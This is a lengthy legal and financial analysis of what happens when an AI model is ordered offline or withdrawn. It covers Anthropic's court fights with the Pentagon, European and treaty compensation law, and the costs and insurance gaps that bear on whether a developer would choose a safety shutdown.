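Courts can also hear constitutional claims unless Congress very clearly bars them. In *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit heard a due process claim even though the statute barred review of the president's decision. A developer could also claim that an order punished it for its speech. Mishcon de Reya noted that the June order came after months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, worried in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to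 AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* about officials forcing "politically unfavored actors" to pull their models. The timing alone would not prove retaliation, especially since the government lifted the controls within three weeks.

A developer can usually appeal to the Commerce Department before going to court. The appeal does not automatically pause the order, and the department's rules set no fixed deadline for a decision, whereas the mining law sets a five-day limit.

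### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence of how courts treat national-security measures against an American AI developer. Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War), determined that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems.

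Hegseth relied on two statutes, and orders under one of them can be challenged only in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9, claiming in both that the government had retaliated against its speech, denied it due process, violated the statutes and acted without good reason.

| | Federal district court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
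| Statute | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| When did it need a chance to respond? | Before the designation | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Did the government retaliate against its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation canceled | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

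Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that a hearing beforehand could have prevented a basic mistake. The Pentagon's main stated fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. Lin also doubted that the fear was genuine. The day after the Pentagon finalized the designation, a senior official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

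The D.C. Circuit took a more deferential view of much the same events. The 2018 Act lets an agency delay notice if an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and a fair opportunity to contest them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. The court held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case and the Pentagon had rejected it.

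This is hard to reconcile with the Hesai decision five weeks earlier, in which the same court would not assume that a missing hearing had been harmless. One difference is that Anthropic eventually saw the evidence in that case and got an answer to its objections, whereas Hesai had no chance to respond before its relisting became final. After June 12, Anthropic met officials but apparently never received the evidence in writing, so its position was somewhere between those two cases.

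The September ruling also affects voluntary shutdowns. The 2018 Act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority gave these words broad dictionary meanings, defining "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On that reading, the Pentagon could argue that a developer with a policy of withdrawing dangerous models is a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to subversive and deceptive acts, which would not include an openly announced safety policy.

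On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's earlier preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

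Both courts were reviewing the Pentagon's choice of suppliers, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere. A government that takes a model away from private customers cannot rely on that freedom, so a court might be more sympathetic to the developer. But neither case involved the Export Control Reform Act, so Anthropic was able to make arguments that would not be available against another order like the one in June.

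### What does a developer get if it wins?

A developer that wins its challenge to a shutdown order normally gets its model back online but no money. The developer can ask for a *stay*, which suspends the order while the case continues, or an *injunction*, which bars the government from enforcing it. Courts consider whether the developer is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and where the public interest lies.

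These remedies can be too slow. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days. Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued, while the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse a stay. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or even hours, but few would do so against a recent national-security order before hearing from the government. In refusing the stay, the D.C. Circuit contrasted the military's needs with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

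A successful lawsuit may also bring only limited relief. In *Hesai*, the court sent the case back for the Pentagon to provide a proper procedure but did not cancel the listing. The Pentagon could hear the company's objections and list it again. Lin went further because she found that the government had no valid grounds for its designation. If a customer sues instead of the developer, an injunction may help only that customer, because in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges not to grant broader relief than the plaintiffs need. In theory, a judge could have ordered the government to let Anthropic serve only Legion.

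Money is much harder to get because of *sovereign immunity*, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress has consented to most suits that do not seek money, and courts have long allowed suits to stop officials from acting unconstitutionally or outside their powers. A developer seeking damages would usually turn to the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue over some wrongs by federal employees. But the Act excludes claims for interference with contracts and does not cover violations of the Constitution as such.

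The Act also has a *discretionary function exception*, which protects decisions that involve judgment about public policy, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to stay online almost certainly involves such judgment. The exception would not protect an official who ignored a specific mandatory rule, such as a requirement to test a model before ordering it offline. Even then, the developer would need to identify a wrong that the Act covers.

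Businesses harmed by a mistaken emergency order may be unable to recover their losses. In March 1989, after an anonymous caller threatened to poison Chilean fruit, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported finding cyanide in two grapes and blocked fruit from Chile from entering the country. Growers and importers sued, claiming that careless laboratory work had caused a needless ban. In *Fisher Bros. v. United States* (1995), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims because their losses came from the FDA commissioner's policy decision, even if that decision relied on bad tests. An AI developer's claim would fail for the same reason if an agency ordered a shutdown after misreading a safety evaluation.

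Suing the officials personally is no easier. A 2022 Supreme Court decision left judges very little room to allow new damages claims against federal officials for constitutional violations, especially in national security cases. Some small companies that win can recover their legal fees, but the main federal fee law excludes companies worth more than $7 million or with more than 500 employees.

A developer's inability to recover damages from the government can help it get an injunction. Courts usually don't treat lost revenue as irreparable harm, because they can order repayment later. Some courts make an exception when immunity would prevent that repayment, though the loss may still have to be severe. The inability to recover damages also weakens the government's case for acting before a hearing. In the Chicago poultry case, the Supreme Court allowed officials to act without a prior hearing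 partly because the owner could sue for damages later, which an AI developer generally cannot do.

### What this means for an agency that is unsure

An agency deciding whether to order a shutdown has little reason to fear a damages claim. It is unlikely to owe damages if the order is a mistake, and the discretionary function exception would often protect the agency if it left the model online and people were hurt. The developer and its customers bear most of the cost of a mistaken order.

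The agency's main legal risk is that a judge will put the order on hold, and it can reduce that risk with little effort. It could suspend the model for five days, give the developer an unclassified summary of the evidence on the first day, and have an official who was not involved in the original decision hear the developer's response before extending the order. Developer staff with security clearances could review any classified evidence. Courts could uphold such an order more easily than an indefinite, unexplained one, and the agency might learn from the response that it had misunderstood the danger.

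An agency that doubts its evidence may be tempted to ask the developer informally to withdraw the model, since a request is harder to challenge in court than an order. But a request would also give the developer a weaker excuse for breaking its contracts with customers, and so more reason to refuse.

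## Would courts or tribunals outside the United States award compensation?

The June 2026 order cut off customers around the world, and other governments could order shutdowns of their own. No court or tribunal outside the United States is publicly known to have decided a compensation claim over the shutdown of an AI model. The closest cases are about software, medicines, guns and cigarettes, and most went against the business that lost money.

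### Business customers in Europe and Britain

A business in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK buys Claude from Anthropic Ireland, Limited, so its contract claim is against that subsidiary even if the American parent decided to shut the model down. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a single arbitrator in Dublin decides disputes with these customers under Irish law.

Irish legislation gives a business customer little help against a clause that disclaims liability for suspensions. The Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980 implies a promise to use due skill and care, but businesses can exclude it in their contract. However, under the Act, a clause excluding liability for false statements that persuade a customer to sign must be fair and reasonable. This would help a customer that bought a year's access to a model the developer was already planning to retire.

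A customer could also cite *Clayton Love v British and Irish Steam Packet*, in which a carrier loaded frozen scampi at the temperature of the outside air and it spoiled. The Irish Supreme Court refused to let the carrier rely on its exclusion clause because the carrier had fundamentally breached the contract. The English courts abandoned that rule in 1980, and an Irish court might do the same. Even under the old rule, a customer that lost one Claude model for 19 days and kept the others would struggle to show that the breach was fundamental.

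British law is tougher on suppliers. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that uses its own standard terms can limit its liability for a breach only as far as is reasonable. The same test applies to a clause that lets it provide no service at all. In *St Albans v ICL*, a software error cost a local council about £1.3 million. The supplier had £50 million of insurance, but its contract capped its liability at £100,000, and the court held the cap unreasonable. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), however, the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limits because two experienced companies had negotiated the deal. A small firm that accepted an AI developer's terms online would argue that its position was like the council's, while a large insurer's position would be closer to Watford's.

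Most of Anthropic's British customers probably can't use the Act, because their contracts are under Irish law. The Act overrides a choice of foreign law only if the supplier imposed it wholly or mainly to evade the Act. Anthropic would answer that it uses Irish law for 32 countries because the supplier is Irish. A British company that buys a model from a British reseller under English law has a better chance of using the Act.

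Banks and insurers in the EU may have stronger contracts. Since January 2025, EU law has required their agreements for critical computer services to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. A bank with that clause could claim compensation if the supplier chose to shut the service down immediately, even if a standard contract might allow it. But a bank with no backup could lose part of its damages for failing to limit its loss. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also expects regulators to ask financial firms about their dependence on a single foreign AI provider.

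### Does a US order excuse a European supplier?

Anthropic Ireland may suspend service if it reasonably believes that "applicable law" prohibits providing it. A French customer would have a weak argument that US law does not apply to a contract between an Irish company and a French one, because the contract forbids customers to provide access where US law prohibits it. The June order also covered entities incorporated abroad, which would include Anthropic Ireland.

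Without such a clause, a supplier's liability would depend on where it had to perform the contract. English courts, which Irish judges often follow, will not require a supplier to do something illegal in the country where the contract must be performed. A supplier is not excused just because the act is illegal in its home country. After President Reagan froze Libyan assets in 1986, the American bank Bankers Trust refused to pay a Libyan bank $131 million from the Libyan bank's London account. An English judge ordered Bankers Trust to pay because it could do so in London without doing anything illegal in New York.

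The location of the servers could therefore matter. If a French company's requests run on computers in Virginia, the supplier can't answer them without breaking US law there. If the model runs in a Dublin data center and nobody in the United States has to do anything, the case is closer to the London account.

The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws, but the US measures it lists concern Cuba and Iran. If the EU added US controls on AI, Anthropic Ireland could face penalties in the EU for obeying US law.

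Anthropic Ireland has an extra argument if its parent withdraws a model voluntarily. Its contract lets it suspend service when "any vendor" cuts off third-party services that it needs, and it could call its parent a vendor. A customer would reply, probably with the better argument, that a parent company is not a third party, since otherwise the group could escape any European contract through an internal decision.

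### Consumers in the EU

Individual subscribers have firmer rights than businesses. A 2019 EU directive on digital services generally entitles consumers to a proportionate refund for any period in which a paid service did not meet the terms of the contract. They can also cancel free of charge if the supplier makes a change that harms their use of the service more than slightly. A contract cannot remove these rights, though each country decides when consumers can also claim damages.

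Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the EEA and Switzerland offer a refund for the rest of a subscription if the customer cancels after a material change. They cap most other liability at six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater. Consumers can sue in their local courts, and the terms do not rule out group claims. But Anthropic does not guarantee that any particular feature will remain available. A subscriber who lost access to Fable 5 but kept Opus 4.8 would have to show that Anthropic had promised Fable 5, for example in an advertisement.

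If these terms still applied in June 2026, new subscribers could cancel within 14 days for any reason and pay only for the share of the service they had received. Somebody who first subscribed on June 9 had until June 23, three days longer than under Anthropic's reported refund offer. An existing subscriber who upgraded to get Fable 5 did not get a new 14-day period.

### When the European Commission recalls a model

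A developer might also seek compensation from a public authority in Europe. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under *Article 101*, a developer that fails to comply can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 340 of the EU treaty requires the EU to make good damage that its institutions cause. The modern test comes from a dispute over suntan oil, *Laboratoires pharmaceutiques Bergaderm and Goupil v Commission* (2000). The Commission had restricted an ingredient suspected of causing cancer. The oil's maker went into liquidation, and the company and its chief executive together sought about 314 million francs (roughly €48 million). The EU's Court of Justice set three conditions for compensation:

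- The EU broke a rule intended to give rights to individuals or companies.
- The breach was sufficiently serious, which normally means that the institution "manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion".
- The breach directly caused the loss.

The suntan oil company lost. The same conditions apply to a national government that breaks EU law.

An illegal recall does not automatically entitle a company to compensation from the EU. In March 2000, the Commission ordered EU countries to withdraw the licenses for a group of slimming drugs. The courts later annulled the order for one manufacturer, Artegodan, because the Commission had no power to make it, and the drug returned to sale in November 2003. Artegodan sought €1.43 million in compensation but received nothing. In *Artegodan v Commission and Germany* (2012), the Court of Justice held that exceeding its powers did not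 by itself make the Commission liable. The company also had to show a serious breach of a rule that protected it, such as the criteria for withdrawing a medicine. The Commission had respected those criteria, because medical experts had come to agree that a slimming drug must work in the long term.

Artegodan's case is the closest European precedent for an AI recall. Under its reasoning, a developer could get a recall annulled because the Commission used the wrong legal power, but still receive no compensation if experts agreed that the model was dangerous. The Court also repeated that public health "must unquestionably take precedence over economic considerations".

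A flawed safety test might not be enough to win compensation either. The Commission's energy labels for vacuum cleaners relied on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson argued this hid how other companies' machines lose suction as they fill up. A court annulled the rule in 2018 because the law required labels to reflect performance "during use". Dyson then claimed €176.1 million, according to Chambers' *Dyson loses a lengthy legal battle against the European Commission*. The Court of Justice rejected the claim in *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2024). The lower court had found the Commission's mistake excusable, partly because the testing was technically complex and there were real doubts about the alternative test. Experts disagree at least as much about how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, so the Commission could make the same defense.

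A developer has a better chance if the Commission did not give it a proper hearing. In 2001, the Commission blocked the electrical company Schneider's takeover of its rival Legrand without respecting Schneider's right to defend itself. The courts treated that as a sufficiently serious breach. Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion but lost most of its case on causation, and received €50,000 (*European Commission v Schneider Electric SA*, 2010).

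Schneider had agreed to sell Legrand at a reduced price while it challenged the decision, and could cancel the sale for €180 million if it won. It won but let the sale go ahead. According to the Court's press release, *The Court sets aside the judgment of the Court of First Instance* (2009), that choice directly caused Schneider's loss on the price. The €50,000 covered only costs of the merger review that the Commission had reopened.

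An AI developer could make a similar mistake by offering to withdraw its model during talks with the Commission. The Commission may hold such talks before it requests a recall, and it can make binding any commitments the developer offers. A developer that had offered the withdrawal would find it hard to blame the Commission for the lost sales. It would be safer to wait for a formal request, object in writing and then comply.

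A company has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a decision but five years to claim damages, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Outline answers to essay questions*. The same guide cites a case in which the courts found lost sales and factory closures too indirect to justify compensation. Customers of a recalled model would probably face the same objection.

### When the recall is lawful

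If the Commission follows the law, the developer has almost no claim, even if the model later proves harmless. In the leading case, the EU's banana import rules broke world trade agreements, so the United States imposed extra duties on unrelated European goods. FIAMM, which made batteries, sought €10.8 million from the EU, and Fedon, which made spectacle cases, sought €2.3 million, according to ASIL's *European Court rejects damages claim from innocent bystanders*.

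The Court of Justice refused compensation because European countries had no shared principle that governments must pay for harm from lawful acts, especially legislation. Its press release, *The Community cannot be called upon to make good damage* (2008), mentions a possible exception for legislation that disproportionately and intolerably impairs the "very substance" of property rights. But the Court added that a company does not own its market share, so a developer that lost its European customers to a competitor during a recall could not claim them as property.

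### Property rights under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of companies as well as people. It binds 46 countries, including Ireland and the UK, and an American company can rely on it if one of those countries orders its model offline. The United States is not a party, so a company cannot use the Convention to challenge the June order. The EU is not a party either, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property in similar terms.

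Judges ask whether the government struck a *fair balance* between the public interest and the owner's rights. Compensation is one factor in that balance. It is normally necessary when the state takes property away, but often unnecessary when the state only controls how the owner uses it. A shutdown that lets the developer keep the model's weights would probably count as control of use.

Safety measures usually survive legal challenges, even when the government doesn't compensate the businesses they harm. In 1996, the UK banned the processing of meat from cattle heads because of mad cow disease. The ban destroyed some specialized businesses, which received no compensation for their lost trade. In 1998, the human rights bodies in Strasbourg rejected their complaint. In 2000, the European Court of Human Rights also rejected a gun dealer's claim for the business it lost when the UK banned most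 handguns. The court reasoned that future income is a possession only once someone has earned it or has an enforceable right to it.

A developer would have a stronger claim if a government singled it out. In *Megadat.com v Moldova* (2008), a regulator canceled the licenses of the country's largest internet provider because it had not reported a change of address in time. Dozens of other companies had made similar mistakes and kept their licenses. The Court found a violation, citing the arbitrary procedure and the unequal treatment. An unexplained order against one AI model while equally capable models stayed on sale would invite the same criticism.

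### Investment treaties

Many countries have signed treaties that let foreign investors take them to international arbitration. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tobacco company used a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay to challenge two rules. One required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette pack. The other allowed only one version of each brand, so Philip Morris had to withdraw seven of its 13 products. The company sought about $22 million. It lost, and the tribunal ordered it to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's legal costs.

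The tribunal in Philip Morris v. Uruguay held that a government does not expropriate a business by regulating in good faith, and proportionately, to protect public health. It asked whether the tobacco rules were reasonable when Uruguay adopted them, so Uruguay did not have to prove that they later reduced smoking. Uruguay had also never promised Philip Morris that its rules would stay the same. A government that shut down a model over a credible pathogen risk could rely on all of this reasoning, and would not have to show that the model had already helped anyone make a weapon.

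One arbitrator dissented in part, finding the single-version rule arbitrary because Uruguay had hardly studied it and no other country had adopted it. Evidence about the dangers of an AI model will often be weaker than the evidence about smoking. A developer would therefore have its best chance of winning compensation against a government that acted without any serious assessment.

Most AI developers could not bring an investment treaty claim, because they would need a suitable treaty and an investment in the country they are suing. Selling access over the internet from abroad may not count as an investment. The United States has no investment treaty with the UK, Ireland, France or China, so Anthropic could not use one against the UK, and a French or Chinese developer could not use one against the United States. American treaties with EU members such as Poland cover those countries' own conduct,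 not a recall by the European Commission. A developer could hold its business through a company in a country with better treaties, but it would have to do so early. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia announced plain cigarette packaging, and a tribunal dismissed the resulting claim as an abuse of rights.

A South Korean developer with an American subsidiary could bring a claim under the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States. But the agreement makes an exception for any measure that either government considers necessary for its essential security. If the United States invoked this exception for a shutdown order, the tribunal would have to accept that it applied.

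## How large is the bill, and would it deter a shutdown?

When a developer shuts down a widely used model, its commercial losses are usually much larger than the legal claims against it. Customers stop paying for a model they cannot use, some move to a competitor, and the developer still has to pay for data centers.

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $60 billion a year, 40% of it from one model, and switches that model off for 19 days. The revenue figure is realistic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), citing the company's amended registration statement, reports that Anthropic's revenue was almost $17.0 billion in the three months to September 30, 2026. That is a rate of about $68 billion a year.

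### Lost revenue and lost customers

The hypothetical model earns $24 billion a year, so 19 days without it cost about $1.25 billion in revenue. This assumes nobody switches to the developer's other models. If half the spending moved to them, the loss would be about $625 million.

The $1.25 billion in lost revenue already includes refunds. Customers who pay by usage stop paying when the model goes offline, but subscribers have paid in advance, so the developer loses their revenue only if it refunds them. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage-based services and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If the hypothetical developer's revenue were split in the same proportions, it would refund subscribers at most $260 million. If it refunded nothing, it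 would lose about $990 million in revenue instead of $1.25 billion.

Permanently losing customers could cost the developer as much as the shutdown. If customers responsible for 5% of the model's revenue left for good, the developer would lose another $1.2 billion in the first year. Contracts would do little to keep them. Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than it earned in that quarter.

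Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Losing a customer may therefore cost the company far more revenue than that customer's current bill. About 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months, and they can best afford to keep a second supplier ready.

The developer's share price may also fall. If the company is worth $1 trillion, a 2% fall removes $20 billion of market value, 16 times the lost revenue. The fall reflects the profits investors expect the company to lose, so adding it to the lost revenue would count much of the same loss twice. The developer does not pay the $20 billion to anyone, but a lower share price hurts it if it needs to raise money, because it has to sell more shares to raise the same amount.

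### Payments for computing capacity

By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the contracts are *take-or-pay*, so Anthropic has to pay for a minimum amount of capacity even if the capacity goes unused.

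About $213.8 billion of the total is more flexible because those arrangements allow termination or depend on conditions not yet met, but much of the rest is firm. Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion in infrastructure contracts listed in its first public filing.

A force majeure clause would probably not release the developer from these payments, because an order to shut down one model does not stop the developer from paying its suppliers, and the chips can run other models.

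Even contracts that the developer can cancel may take too long to end to help. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic, Amended*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). Either side can end the two agreements on 90 days' notice, but not before January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. Those 90 days would cost about $9.3 billion. Canceling would also be risky if the model might return. *Anthropic*, a note by Rolfes (2026) for the research firm PitchBook, estimates that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in spare capacity, reworked systems and slower service.

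The developer would owe these payments even without a shutdown, so they don't add to the cost of one, but they explain why switching the model off saves so little. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers, about 15% of its revenue. At the same share of revenue, serving the hypothetical model for 19 days would cost about $180 million. If the developer could avoid a little over a quarter of that, it would save $50 million, and its net loss would be $1.2 billion.

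A developer as short of computing capacity as Anthropic could use a suspended model's chips to train its next one instead of leaving them idle. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the same six months, four times what it spent on serving customers. In the third quarter, it also paid $5.0 billion for capacity under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

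A permanent withdrawal would be more dangerous. If Anthropic permanently lost 40% of its revenue, it would earn about $41 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, well below the $69.8 billion due to its suppliers and landlords. It could cover the gap for some time, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A smaller developer with the same ratio of revenue to payments due, but no such reserve, could fail.

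### Lenders and debt covenants

A *debt covenant* is a promise that a borrower makes in a loan agreement, apart from the promise to repay. For example, the borrower may have to hold a minimum amount of cash or keep its debt below a certain multiple of its earnings. If it breaks the promise, the lender can usually refuse to lend more, charge a higher rate or demand early repayment. Many agreements also have a *cross-default* clause, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on the others.

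A short shutdown could put a developer in breach of a loan covenant even if it never misses a payment. Suppose a developer owes $18 billion and has promised to keep its debt below three times its annual earnings. If it earns $6.5 billion a year, it can owe up to $19.5 billion. A shutdown that cuts earnings by $1.2 billion lowers the limit to $15.9 billion and puts the developer in breach. Lenders often waive a breach like this for a fee, because they would rather have a paying borrower than a bankrupt one. They are less likely to do so if the model may never return.

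Anthropic is unlikely to run into this problem over 19 days, since $1.2 billion is less than 1% of its available money. The longer-term funding that pays for its chips is more exposed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which the chip company Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On $5 billion of notes, the difference would be $200 million a year. A shutdown would presumably trigger the higher rate only if it led Anthropic to break the agreement.

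Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which are blacked out in the public version of the contract. If Anthropic had been close to missing a target, losing a model for 19 days could have delayed funding many times larger than the lost sales.

Outside lenders also depend on Anthropic's revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that banks, insurers and private-credit funds lend money to build AI infrastructure because a developer has promised years of lease payments, with the equipment as collateral. In October 2026, banks announced a $63 billion arrangement of this kind, in which a new company will lease Broadcom hardware to Anthropic (EconoTimes, *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic*, 2026). These lenders lose nothing in a shutdown as long as the lease payments continue, but they might charge more interest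 on later loans. An extra half a percentage point on $63 billion would add $315 million a year.

### Would insurance pay?

Insurance would probably cover very little of the lost revenue. The exact wording of each policy matters, but the usual terms leave large gaps.

| Policy | Voluntary shutdown | Ordered shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Business interruption | Usually nothing, because no property is damaged | Usually nothing, for the same reason |
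| Cyber | Possibly, if the developer stopped the model to contain a hack | Often excluded as government action |
| Professional liability | Some customer claims of negligence, but not refunds | The same, though fewer claims would succeed |
| Directors' and officers' | Defense costs and settlements in shareholder suits | The same |

Companies usually buy *business interruption insurance* as part of their property insurance. It replaces income lost because of physical damage, such as a fire at a data center. Some policies also cover orders by public authorities, but normally only if damage to nearby property led to the order. During the Covid-19 pandemic, most American courts rejected claims by closed businesses because the virus had not physically damaged their premises. A developer whose model was shut down would have the same difficulty if its servers were undamaged.

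*Cyber insurance* can cover lost income even when there is no physical damage. Some policies pay when a company deliberately turns off its own systems to stop an attack from spreading. Such a policy could help a developer that withdrew a model because hackers had taken control of it. It would probably not help if the model worked as designed but could assist someone making a pathogen, because there would be no attack on the developer's systems.

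A customer's own cyber policy may cover an outage at a supplier, often after a waiting period of eight hours or more. But such policies often require the outage to be unintentional. The insurer would argue that the developer intended the shutdown, and the customer would answer that it, the policyholder, did not. If a government ordered the shutdown, the claim could also fail because many cyber policies exclude losses from government action.

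*Directors' and officers' insurance* covers claims against a company's leaders, such as the first Boeing derivative suit, and often securities suits against the company. It would protect directors whether they chose to shut down the model or obeyed an order to do so, but it would not replace the company's lost revenue.

Insurance can therefore make a shutdown less attractive. If a policy covers some of the harm a dangerous model causes but none of the revenue lost by withdrawing it, the developer has more reason to keep the model running. This effect may be small for the worst disasters, since Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to pay for one.

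### Adding up the bill

Legal claims are the hardest part of the bill to estimate. The standard liability caps equal what each customer paid for all of the developer's models over twelve months, so together they come to $60 billion, the developer's entire annual revenue.

The developer would owe $60 billion only if every customer sued, proved a breach, and showed recoverable losses at least as large as a year's fees. For a customer that used only the suspended model, those losses would have to be about 19 times what it paid for the days the model was unavailable. Losses that large would mostly be lost profits, which the standard contracts generally exclude.

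A more realistic estimate starts with the cost of substitutes. The insurance company in the earlier example spent $175,000 more on a substitute than its fees for the 19 days, an extra cost equal to 28% of those fees. If every customer recovered the same percentage of its fees, the developer would pay about $350 million. Many would recover nothing, so $300 million is a generous estimate of the damages, even with some legal fees included.

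| Item | Amount | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost over 19 days | $1.25 billion | Include |
| Refunds to subscribers | Up to $260 million | Already in lost revenue |
| Computing costs avoided | $50 million | Subtract |
| Damages and legal fees | $300 million | Include |
| **Total if customers return** | **$1.5 billion** | |
| Customers with 5% of the model's revenue leave | $1.2 billion in the first year | Add if it happens |
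| Sum of all liability caps | $60 billion | A ceiling, not a forecast |

Legal payouts make up a fifth of the $1.5 billion, or about a ninth of the $2.7 billion total if some customers leave for good.

### When would a developer choose to stop?

A simple rule shows how much these costs might affect a voluntary shutdown. A developer that cares only about its own money should stop if

*q × D > R + K*

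where *q* is the chance that the danger is real, *D* is what the developer itself would lose if it carried on and the danger was real, *R* is the revenue lost in a shutdown after subtracting savings, and *K* is the legal payouts caused by the shutdown. The left side is the expected cost of carrying on, and the right side is the cost of stopping. Dividing the right side by *D* gives the lowest probability of danger at which stopping pays.

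Suppose *D* is $30 billion, *R* is $1.2 billion and *K* is $0.3 billion. Stopping costs $1.5 billion, or 5% of *D*, so the developer should stop if it thinks the chance of danger is above 5%. Removing legal payouts would lower the threshold to 4%. The payouts would change the decision only if the developer's estimate fell between those two figures.

| Situation | Threshold with legal payouts | Threshold without them |
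|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 5% | 4% |
| Half of the lost spending moves to the developer's other models | 3% | 2% |
| Customers with 5% of the model's revenue leave for a year | 9% | 8% |
| The developer expects to lose only $10 billion if the danger is real | 15% | 12% |
| Customers can recover lost profits of $10 billion | 37% | 4% |

Legal payouts affect the decision to shut down most when customers can claim their lost profits. The insurance company's lost profit was eight times its fees for the missing days. If all customers lost profits at that rate and could recover them, the developer would owe about $10 billion and would need to be more than 37% sure of the danger before stopping. If it somehow owed the full $60 billion, it would not stop even if certain of the danger, because stopping would cost it twice as much as the disaster would. Excluding lost profits from liability therefore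 helps keep a safety shutdown affordable, although it leaves customers to bear the loss.

Payouts could also be higher if the developer had promised many customers a named model for a fixed term, or if a sudden shutdown injured patients. They make up a larger share of a shutdown's cost, possibly a third or more, when the developer loses little revenue, for instance because customers can easily move to another of its models.

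Evidence that raises *q* also tends to lower *K*, because strong test results give a developer a better excuse for breaking its contracts. Fear of legal claims is therefore most likely to discourage a shutdown when the warning signs are weak or disputed. The developer may then prefer to wait for a government order, which would give it a better defense, but the model would keep running in the meantime.

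A board that worries about its share price has to count the fall after a disaster as well as the fall after a shutdown. If a shutdown would take 2% off the company's value and a disaster might take 40%, the threshold is 2% divided by 40%, which is again 5%. Comparing the 2% fall with only a $30 billion disaster cost multiplied by a small probability would make the shutdown look much worse, because it leaves out the disaster's effect on the share price.

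The biggest problem with the rule is that *D* leaves out most of the harm to other people. If an attacker used a model to help cause a pandemic, the families of those killed might be unable to prove which model had helped, or whether it had made a difference. Even if they won, they could not collect more than the developer and its insurers could pay.

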